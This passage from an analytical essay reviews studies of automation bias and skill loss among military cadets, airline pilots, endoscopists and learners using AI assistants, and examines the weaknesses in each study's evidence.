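Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time, and civilians 18.2 per cent.

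The cadets also rightly changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while it made little difference whether the adviser was human. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI may explain this, though they admit they can't prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right when practising against the civilians' 52 per cent, and the statistical adjustment may not completely remove that advantage. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, when far fewer people had used AI.

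Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice from an algorithm, in 44 per cent of the cadets' trials (229 of 516), but this is probably not strong evidence that people reject good advice. The 516 trials seem to include every easy round with an algorithm, so only about 258 of them can have involved correct advice. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, the first answer was wrong and the algorithm's advice right in only about 60. In most of the 229 "rejections", therefore, the cadet was probably already right, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it.

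A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, contrary to widespread fears of automation bias. The aversion was especially evident when a strike would cause high collateral damage. When the system included explanations, participants were less averse and evaluated its recommendations more thoughtfully.

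This study is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers automatically trust targeting software, but it is weaker evidence against the officers' testimony about Lavender. The study compared recommendations from AI and from human analysts, according to a reader's summary in the comments on Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026). Someone can prefer an analyst's proposals and still approve most of the software's without much thought. Another commenter wondered whether participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. Participants were also not working through dozens of names a day under a commander who wanted more targets. The first commenter adds that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, which suggests that an approval may reflect an officer's feelings about the enemy as well as trust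 in the machine.

Only one of these experiments with military participants combines long use of an adviser with a moral question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. Each cadet then considered an imaginary war and chose among five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians, which would kill six million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers, which would kill four million. The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths and later recommended minimising civilian deaths.

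After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and the proportion was almost the same whether the adviser was a robot or a human. After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, and about half of the 30 ended with their original answer. To explain their choices, the cadets mostly cited the number of deaths or the duty to protect civilians, and very few said they were following the adviser. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and another called the human adviser an idiot.

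The cadets' moral judgements were easy to sway, but the cadets may have been reconsidering rather than deferring, because each recommendation drew attention to something that matters. The study also can't show whether three months with an adviser made them easier to sway, because Tossell and colleagues didn't give them the dilemma before the three months began and had no comparison group that answered three times without advice.

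Officers further into their careers might behave differently from cadets. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. But their answers may not reflect which recommendations they actually approve.

### What approval rates and review times can show

Armies could easily count how many recommendations their officers approve, but they would learn little about deference from the number. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If no reviewer rejects a lawful target, a perfect reviewer would approve 900, the strong reviewer 940, the weak one 970, and someone who never looked all 1,000. The strong and weak reviewers' approval rates differ by only three percentage points. An officer who approved 940 could also be a perfect reviewer of a better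 machine, or could have rejected 60 files at random.

To learn more about whether officers defer to the machine, an army would have to know which recommendations were wrong and count how many of those its officers approved. The Israeli army's check of Lavender's list did not include that count.

Deference is easier to detect when a person initially disagrees with the machine than when they agree. In Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, about 79 per cent of the final answers matched the robot's advice. Those answers alone might have suggested that a competent machine and competent people usually agreed. The researchers could detect the deference because they had recorded what participants thought before hearing the robot. Horowitz and Kahn and the West Point experimenters did the same. An officer who sees the recommendation first may never form an opinion of his own to compare with it.

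Participants in all these experiments answered before seeing the machine's recommendation, which may also have reduced their deference. Holbrook and colleagues suggest this kind of prior deliberation as a possible remedy for overtrust, and Lavender's users did not have to do it. The advisers in the experiments were also wrong half the time, whereas a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems. For both reasons, officers using a mostly reliable system may defer more than these participants did.

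According to *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, legal discussion of how to verify AI-proposed targets has concentrated on human operators, especially how long they have to decide and what they know. Nobody can read an intelligence file in 20 seconds, but an experienced officer might need only that long to reject a bad proposal, and a brief final approval can follow an hour of work by somebody else.

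A long review doesn't show that an officer judged independently either. Holbrook's participants could look at the returned image for as long as they liked and still deferred to the machine in most disagreements. The West Point cadets had only seconds to identify each aircraft but seldom followed wrong advice. How much a reviewer can check, and how good he is at checking, may matter more than how long he takes.

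Kahn and colleagues, relying on a 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, think that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. But B. was describing his own work, and the two accounts are compatible if commanders accepted enough risk to allow such brief checks.

Officers may also approve recommendations because their army tells them to. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft that their software had misidentified. French and Lindsay blame crews who were unwilling to use their veto. Horowitz and Kahn also point to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. If procedures required officers to trust software too much, Kahn and colleagues would attribute the mistake to the commanders,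 not to automation bias. But officers who approve targets under such a procedure get no more practice in judgement than officers who trust the software too much on their own. Experiments on individual cadets can't detect such deference, because nobody has ordered the cadets to agree with the machine.

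## What cockpit automation did to pilots' skills

*Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes aircraft operators that require full automation at all times except during take-off and landing. Others encourage crews to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. Under either policy, pilots who once flew the aircraft themselves now spend much of their time supervising the computers that fly it.

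Aviation has become the standard comparison for deskilling because pilots moved to automation so thoroughly and because researchers can measure their performance, for example by recording how many feet a pilot strays from an assigned altitude in a simulator. No instrument measures how sound an officer's judgement of proportionality is.

Flying skills fade at different rates. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill in scanning the instruments and working the controls, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. These include remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising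 that something is wrong.

Airline pilots, by contrast, sit in the cockpit and watch a machine do the work. Casner and colleagues studied whether watching is enough to preserve their skills.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, took part in the experiment. Each spent about five hours on it, mostly in a NASA simulator. A copilot who worked for the researchers carried out any task the pilot delegated but never pointed out a problem or suggested a solution.

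To test hand-eye skill, the researchers varied the automation. Pilots flew part of the route on autopilot, part by hand with an automatic throttle and a flight director (a display that shows which control inputs to make), and part by hand from the basic instruments alone, which pilots call flying on raw data. An error meant straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or drifting so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale. The table gives the share of assignments in which pilots made at least one such error. In a missed approach, the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away.

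| Task | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: alignment with runway | not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: angle of descent | not tested | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: altitude | not tested | 0% | 0% |
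| Missed approach: course | not tested | 6% | 13% |
| Missed approach: speed | not tested | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: altitude | not tested | 0% | 6% |

Casner and colleagues conclude that hand-eye skill was rusty but largely intact, although only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The only statistically significant difference was in speed during the missed approach. The paper's text links the higher error rate to the flight director, but its table lists it under raw data. "Largely intact" is generous for 12 speed errors in 32 attempts, and with so few pilots the researchers could easily have missed smaller differences.

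The pilots did worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and steers it along the route, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had learned this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen could tune a beacon and 15 could fly to it. They had more trouble working out what to do next. Four pilots read a lower altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Four never set the course for the final approach, and seven misjudged the point at which they had to give up the landing. Three went below the minimum altitude. Six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

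The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the usual warnings. Pilots said that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, but they had more trouble diagnosing the faults and responding to them. Five pilots never checked their faulty altimeter against the working ones in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. Only nine of the 16 worked out what was wrong with the heading indicator. When a blockage made every airspeed reading false, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight did so at least four times. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling indications in their airline's training did no better, perhaps because the training covers only a few familiar failures.

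Casner and colleagues infer that these pilots had lost cognitive skill, but they had no earlier results to compare with, and no group of pilots who still navigated by beacon every week. Some of the tasks may simply have been hard. A false airspeed reading would trouble most crews if no instrument in the cockpit showed the correct airspeed.

### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time on autopilot, 11.7 per cent when they flew by hand with the flight director and 6.9 per cent on raw data. One stated purpose of cockpit automation is to give pilots more time to follow the progress of the flight, but these pilots spent some of that time thinking about other things.

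Pilots whose minds wandered more did not fly measurably worse by hand, but they made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing lose the ability to do it themselves. If so, people who supervise a machine attentively might keep their skills. But tiredness or lower ability could also make a pilot both daydream and navigate badly. The correlations are also imprecise because there were only 16 pilots. A measured value of 0.56 is compatible with a true value between about 0.1 and 0.8.

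Disengagement alone doesn't explain the navigation errors well. Once the flight management computer was off, the pilots' thoughts wandered only 5 per cent of the time, down from 20 per cent, but they still lost track of where they were in the procedure.

All of these pilots had learned to fly on raw data before they relied on automation. The experiment therefore did not test whether early reliance on automation keeps pilots from acquiring manual skills in the first place, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer hold if flying schools spend less time on the basics.

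### Recent landings and fine control

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, reached a gloomier conclusion about flying by hand. One European airline chose the 126 participants at random from its pilots. Casner's pilots were volunteers, and the most confident pilots are likely to volunteer for such a test.

*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) further analyses the same flights. The pilots flew a ten-minute simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and light rain, with cloud down to 270 feet and no autopilot or flight director. Half the groups flew short-haul routes and had made about 16 landings in the previous 30 days, while the long-haul pilots had made two or three. They strayed further from the ideal path than the short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or the years since flight school.

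An earlier paper from the same research group, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, found that seven of 27 long-haul captains exceeded the deviations allowed in a licence test, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. The captains were also 20 years older on average, but the larger study made age a less likely explanation by including long-haul first officers, who averaged 36, and short-haul captains, who averaged 43.

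Every long-haul pilot in the study flew an Airbus A340, and every short-haul pilot flew an A320, which weighs less than a quarter as much. Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike, but the study could not rule out that they account for some of the difference between the two groups of pilots, and nobody can say how much.

Haslbeck and Hoermann compared short-haul pilots, who land often, with long-haul pilots, who seldom do. Both groups have autopilots, so the result is good evidence that practice matters but only indirect evidence for the subtitle's claim that automation "erodes" fine-motor skills.

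Some of the difference may also come from how the pilots chose to fly. When following the angle of descent, 78 per cent of short-haul pilots kept making small corrections, compared with 57 per cent of long-haul pilots. More of the long-haul pilots accepted a steady small error, which takes less effort. All the pilots were told to be as accurate as possible, so this was probably not deliberate slacking, but a pilot who tolerates an error may still be able to correct it.

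The two research teams can both be right about hand-flying because they used different standards. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far it moved. A long-haul pilot can fly an imprecise approach that only Haslbeck and Hoermann's method detects. Casner's sample also included too few pilots with recent raw-data practice to show much benefit from it. Both teams agree that pilots need some practice to maintain even well-learned hand-flying skills.

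### Pilots who stopped flying

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later funded a more detailed study of cognitive skill. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had been away from flying for six to 12 months and eight who had been away for one to two years. All 24 flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles in seven parts. About five months later, 11 of the 16 who had been away flew it again.

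Pilots' ability to collect information, integrate it and make estimates from it appeared to suffer most, while prediction, planning and communication appeared to suffer less. One pilot who had been away for more than a year admitted to having "the comfort and confidence but not the performance". Pilots who had been away often knew what they wanted to find out, such as the distance to Los Angeles, but couldn't remember which page of the flight computer displayed it. When air traffic control asked for a faster climb, they took five to eight seconds longer to act. On the return visit, three of the five pilots who agreed to that request miscalculated the rate of climb they needed.

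None of this caused much trouble in the air. All 24 pilots met the altitude limits on the way down and made a stable landing. On the second visit, 10 of the 11 pilots did so again, and the other broke off the approach. The pilots' recall improved during the first session, which suggests that some of what they had lost was easy to recover.

The study measures the effects of time away from the cockpit, not of sitting in it while a computer flies. Knowledge of the automation was among the first things to fade, so these pilots had partly forgotten how to supervise it. Half of the 24 pilots entered a holding pattern incorrectly, with no difference between those who had been away and those who had not. Lubold and colleagues suggest that routine can weaken knowledge too, because people who always do a task the same way no longer have to recall how it works. But the pilots may never have learned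 to program a hold properly. With only four pilots per group in each type of aircraft, chance could explain many of the smaller differences.

### Where pilots look

Automation also changes what pilots do within a single flight, before they have had time to lose any skill. Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues tracked the eyes of 20 Airbus A320 pilots in a full-flight simulator (*Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*). The pilots flew every approach by hand, using either both the flight director and automatic thrust, the flight director alone, or neither.

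Without either aid, the pilots strayed further from the path, and five of the 20 had to abandon the approach. They rated their workload at 24 with both aids, 44 with one and 86 with none. With the aids on, they looked less at the instruments that show whether the aircraft is on its path and more at the display that contains the flight director's commands. This is sensible when the commands are right, but Mercier and colleagues fear that it leaves pilots slower to recover when the commands are wrong, though they did not test that.

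The monitoring pilots looked at the instruments in much the same way regardless of which aids were on. Someone assigned to check can apparently keep checking, at least during one approach with researchers watching. But Mercier and colleagues also raise the possibility that these pilots failed to adapt when the other pilot was struggling.

Pilots can take over a task from automation without being overloaded. In *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025), pilots controlled the thrust themselves during cruise, and recordings of their brain activity suggested that they were more alert and less drowsy. They also reacted faster, without a significant increase in mental workload. Cruise is the quietest part of a flight, which probably explains why the extra burden was so much smaller than in Mercier's approaches.

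None of these studies followed the same pilots over the years as they came to rely on automation. Casner and Mercier tested people in a single session or visit, Haslbeck and Hoermann compared different pilots, and Lubold's follow-up covered five months. A convincing study would test new pilots' skills at the end of training, give some regular hand-flying and others very little, and test them all again several years later. Airlines already record most of the data such a study would need.

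### Rules that count flights, not practice

Casner and colleagues explain that a pilot in the United States can go almost two years without flying and still fly in good visibility, provided there are no passengers. The limit is six months for flying on instruments, which is more mentally demanding. They think research like the 1971 experiment influenced this difference. But these recency rules guard against inactivity, and an airline pilot who supervises an autopilot is still flying regularly. The pilots in Casner's study had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year and could still lose track of where they were.

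Simulator checks are meant to make up for limited hand-flying on regular flights. In 2019, the United States and three other countries presented a working paper to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency* lists what the US Federal Aviation Administration requires of airline pilots, including arrivals and departures flown by hand, recovery from a full stall and flying without reliable airspeed. Still, in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025) points out that current rules don't require regular hand-flying between annual checks, and that flying a brief segment well in a check may hide a lack of practice during the rest of the year.

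Regulators mostly leave hand-flying practice to the airlines. In a 2017 alert, the FAA recommended that airlines let pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe, and it published fuller guidance in 2022. EASA also encourages hand-flying, but its advice is not mandatory. It wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise with passengers on board, taking into account traffic, weather and the crew's experience.

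Nobody has a good basis for saying how much practice is enough. Leonidov uses a forgetting curve, R(t) = R(0)e^(−λt), where R(t) is the skill remaining after time t without practice and λ is the rate of forgetting. If cognitive skill falls by 30 per cent in four months, as Leonidov assumes, λ is about 0.09 per month and a pilot drops below 80 per cent of the original skill after two and a half months. Leonidov credits the 30 per cent to Casner and colleagues, but they never measured a decline over time. In their paper, four months is the length of the break in the 1971 experiment, and 30 per cent is roughly the share of variation in navigation errors that wandering thoughts accounted for. The curve may have the right shape, but training schedules should not be based on the 30 per cent figure.

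Even where an airline allows hand-flying, pilots may avoid it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines. Respondents said pilots fear that flight-data monitoring, the routine analysis of recordings from every flight, will reveal an imprecise approach and make them look like "the bad guys". EASA recommends this same monitoring as the way to find out whether hand-flying causes problems. The respondents were managers describing their pilots, and 30 per cent admitted they knew little about how well those pilots flew by hand. One also commented that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones, which could keep them from acquiring the skill in the first place.

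### A safer way to fly

*ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that an ICAO working group found many pilots too reliant on automation and deficient in basic hand-flying. The group attributed this to training and guidance that had not kept up with the technology. According to the 2019 working paper, errors in manual flying contributed to 92 per cent of the world's accidents related to flight-path management between 2009 and 2016. But this figure covers only accidents in which the aircraft's path had already gone wrong, and even a pilot with excellent skills can make an error in an emergency.

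EASA and the countries behind the working paper both say that automation has made flying safer overall. Leonidov counted 73 airliner losses of control in about 450 million flight hours between 2010 and 2024, or one in roughly six million hours. In 41 of these cases, reports cited poor manual flying, slow recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. So pilots may well have lost some skill while their passengers became safer. Writers who put outcomes first would accept the same trade-off for armies.

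Accident reports can't show whether automation could have made flying as safe with less loss of pilots' skills. They cover accidents that happened after the automation failed or confused the crew, but not flights where an autopilot prevented a tired pilot's mistake, or where a well-practised pilot took over from a faulty autopilot and landed.

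## What decision aids did to clinicians' skills

Unlike an autopilot, many of the aids that doctors use leave the work to the doctor and only mark what deserves a look, much as Maven does with its yellow boxes. Researchers have studied such aids most closely in colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the camera back. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, describe software that analyses the live video and puts a green box around anything that looks like a growth. The doctor decides whether the box contains one, and also has to notice growths the software missed.

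An officer using targeting software has the same two jobs as an endoscopist but usually gets worse feedback. The endoscopist soon learns whether the software's box was right, because a laboratory examines the removed tissue, but the officer may never learn who was in the targeted vehicle.

Hospitals have good reasons to use such aids. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial with 685 patients in which doctors using a detection aid found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 per cent of patients, compared with 40.4 per cent without it. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the scan-reading workload by 44 per cent. Smaller studies in the same review found that doctors read scans much less accurately when the aid was wrong. But comparing doctors with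 and without an aid doesn't show whether using it changes how well they work when it is off. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports a survey of US health workers in which 77 per cent of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, were the first to look for such a change in routine practice. Four Polish centres installed a detection aid in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the aid in the three months or so before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

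Before the aid arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days when the aid was off, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Patients of doctors who find adenomas more often are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so a lasting drop of this size would matter.

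The two groups of patients differed, however. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but it was also younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and younger people have fewer. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower in the later group. They could not adjust for every difference, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

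Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to see people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the aid to 1,382 after it, including those done with the aid on. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a heavier workload could have tired the doctors or left them less time. But these figures leave out screening colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. The suspension may have mattered more because it changed which patients the doctors saw, as people who had been waiting for months may have had less urgent symptoms and fewer growths.

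The results with the aid on are also puzzling, because the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no better than before the centres installed it. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. With the same improvement here, doctors with undiminished skill would have reached about 34 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of aids by comparing them with doctors whose unaided work had already deteriorated. But anything that reduced detection both with and without the aid, such as a group of patients with fewer adenomas, would produce the same pattern.

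The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before (0.063 per colonoscopy, compared with 0.062). But advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half. Overall adenoma detection fell at all four centres, and most at the two that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results are followed by more ordinary ones.

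### No decline in Japan or Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for much longer, from January 2021 to December 2023. Their Japanese centre installed an aid in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched similar patients from the two kinds of room, which left 4,712 for analysis, and used a running total to track whether detection improved or worsened over time.

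Detection without the aid did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients before the aid was introduced improved even in the rooms without it, while doctors with lower detection rates stayed about the same. However, doctors may improve over three years anyway, and the study had no group that never used the aid, so it can't show whether these doctors would have improved more if they had never used it.

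In February 2026 the journal *Endoscopy* published an exchange about a different risk, that the aid might distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Henry and East (2026) suggested this in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noting that Okumura's doctors had found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers without the aid. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for the aid to make much difference. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients had differed in some unmeasured way.

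The percentages in the reply make the difference look larger than it was. The researchers give cancer rates of 1.8 per cent without the aid and 0.7 per cent with it, based on 31 and 16 cancers. Each group had 2,356 patients, so 31 cancers would be 1.3 per cent of patients. The published percentages make sense only if the researchers divided by the number of growths found, which would be about 1,700 without the aid and 2,400 with it. With that method, finding many extra small growths lowers the percentage of serious ones even if doctors miss none of the serious ones. The two groups had almost the same number of high-grade adenomas, whose cells are severely abnormal (79 without the aid and 72 with it). The difference in cancers remains, but chance alone would produce one at least as large about three times in a hundred, so the result is reason to take Henry and East's worry seriously but not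 enough to accept it.

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing what happens when doctors lose the aid. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 endoscopists examined 5,013 patients, first without an aid, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted how often a doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across. The Polish study counted adenomas, so the percentages in this table can be compared along each row but not between the two countries.

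| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | Later, without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The aid helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was turned off, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss, and its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five points. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

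Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Norwegian results differ from the Polish ones because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the aid by the time researchers measured their unaided work, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If the Polish drop was real, it may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the aid.

### Skill decay or disengagement

Three months is very little time for a doctor with almost 28 years of experience to lose a skill. Osmani doubts that it could happen so fast and suggests that the Polish doctors may just have changed their habits. The pilots in the 1971 experiment lost cognitive skill almost as fast, but they had stopped flying altogether. The Polish doctors kept doing colonoscopies, and the aid was off for nearly half of the ones in the study, so they can hardly have lost their skill through disuse.

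Budzyń and colleagues' explanation also describes disengagement, although their title uses the word "deskilling". They think that doctors who rely on an aid may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when watching colonoscopy videos with a detection aid. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks this reduced eye movement could be how long use of an aid affects performance. A doctor used to waiting for the aid's green box might still search less of the screen when working without the aid.

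Zhou also criticises the Polish study for not reporting withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back. This could have helped to distinguish disengagement from skill decay. If the doctors had started to withdraw the camera faster, they were probably making less effort. If they had taken just as long but found fewer adenomas, they might have become worse at recognising them, although they might also have been paying less attention.

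The Norwegian results also fit disengagement better than skill loss, if the aid had any effect at all, because doctors who had lost a skill should have kept performing worse for a while after the aid was removed. None of the three studies shows what happens to people who rely on an aid for years and never work without it. The experienced Norwegian doctors used the aid for only a few months, and the doctors in Poland and Japan kept doing some colonoscopies unaided, whereas an officer who only ever approves finished target files gets no unaided practice.

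A group of accountants came closer to that situation. They had relied for more than a decade on an automated accounting system that didn't use AI. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, as described in Scientific American. This is better evidence of skill decay than anything from endoscopy, although accounting procedures may be easier to forget than what an adenoma looks like.

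### Learning with the answer at hand

All the endoscopists in these studies had learned at least the basics before they used the aid, so the studies can't test whether using an aid keeps people from acquiring a skill in the first place, which medical writers call "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the term to Berzin and Topol. Two sets of experiments outside medicine have tested how people learn when a machine can give them the answer.

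In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study for the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant. The engineers who had used it had not finished the tasks significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the others.

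The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. This bears on Vallor's premise about who is competent to overrule a machine, because supervising an AI programmer mainly means spotting its errors, and the engineers who had relied on AI were worst at that. But the engineers had less than an hour to learn, and the researchers had told them to work as fast as they could, which encourages people to let the machine do the work.

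Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and sorted 24 of the 26 who had it into six groups.

| How the engineers used the assistant | Number | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find or check errors | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |
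| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |

Half of these engineers did about as well as people without AI, or better. The groups are tiny and the engineers chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked more questions. Even so, the first and fourth groups show why output is a poor guide to learning. Both had the assistant write their code, and a manager who saw only the finished programs could not have told them apart. Two lieutenants could likewise approve the same targets after learning very different amounts about them.

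*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that was preloaded with the solutions and would give them to anyone who typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, compared with 74 per cent and 11 per cent for people who had never had it.

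The first experiment exaggerated the effect because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept many in the other group, who had got their answers from the assistant. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the assistant, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six (71 and 77 per cent). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap of 13 points (76 and 89 per cent), and people who had used AI skipped 8 per cent of the questions, compared with 1 per cent for those who had not.

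In the second and third experiments, skipped problems account for about half of the gap, and wrong answers for the rest. Skipping looks like disengagement, since wrong answers carried no penalty. The wrong answers are harder to interpret. People without the assistant had just practised on 11 similar problems, so they may have learned something the others missed, but the others may also have made more mistakes because they had stopped trying hard.

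How people had used the assistant mattered, as it had with the engineers. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those who had the assistant said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had the assistant. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, so it is less likely that those who asked for answers were weaker at fractions, but they may have been less patient from the start.

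These effects appeared within about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards. They say they don't know whether the effects last even a few hours or build up with daily use. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing data can't answer these questions for the wider population either. AI companies' usage records show which tasks people do with AI, but not whether they get better at doing them alone. Controlled experiments measure that in only a few settings. Fan proposes linking usage records, with people's consent, to tests they take without AI. An army could do the same for the users of its targeting software.

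### Trainees who learned with an aid

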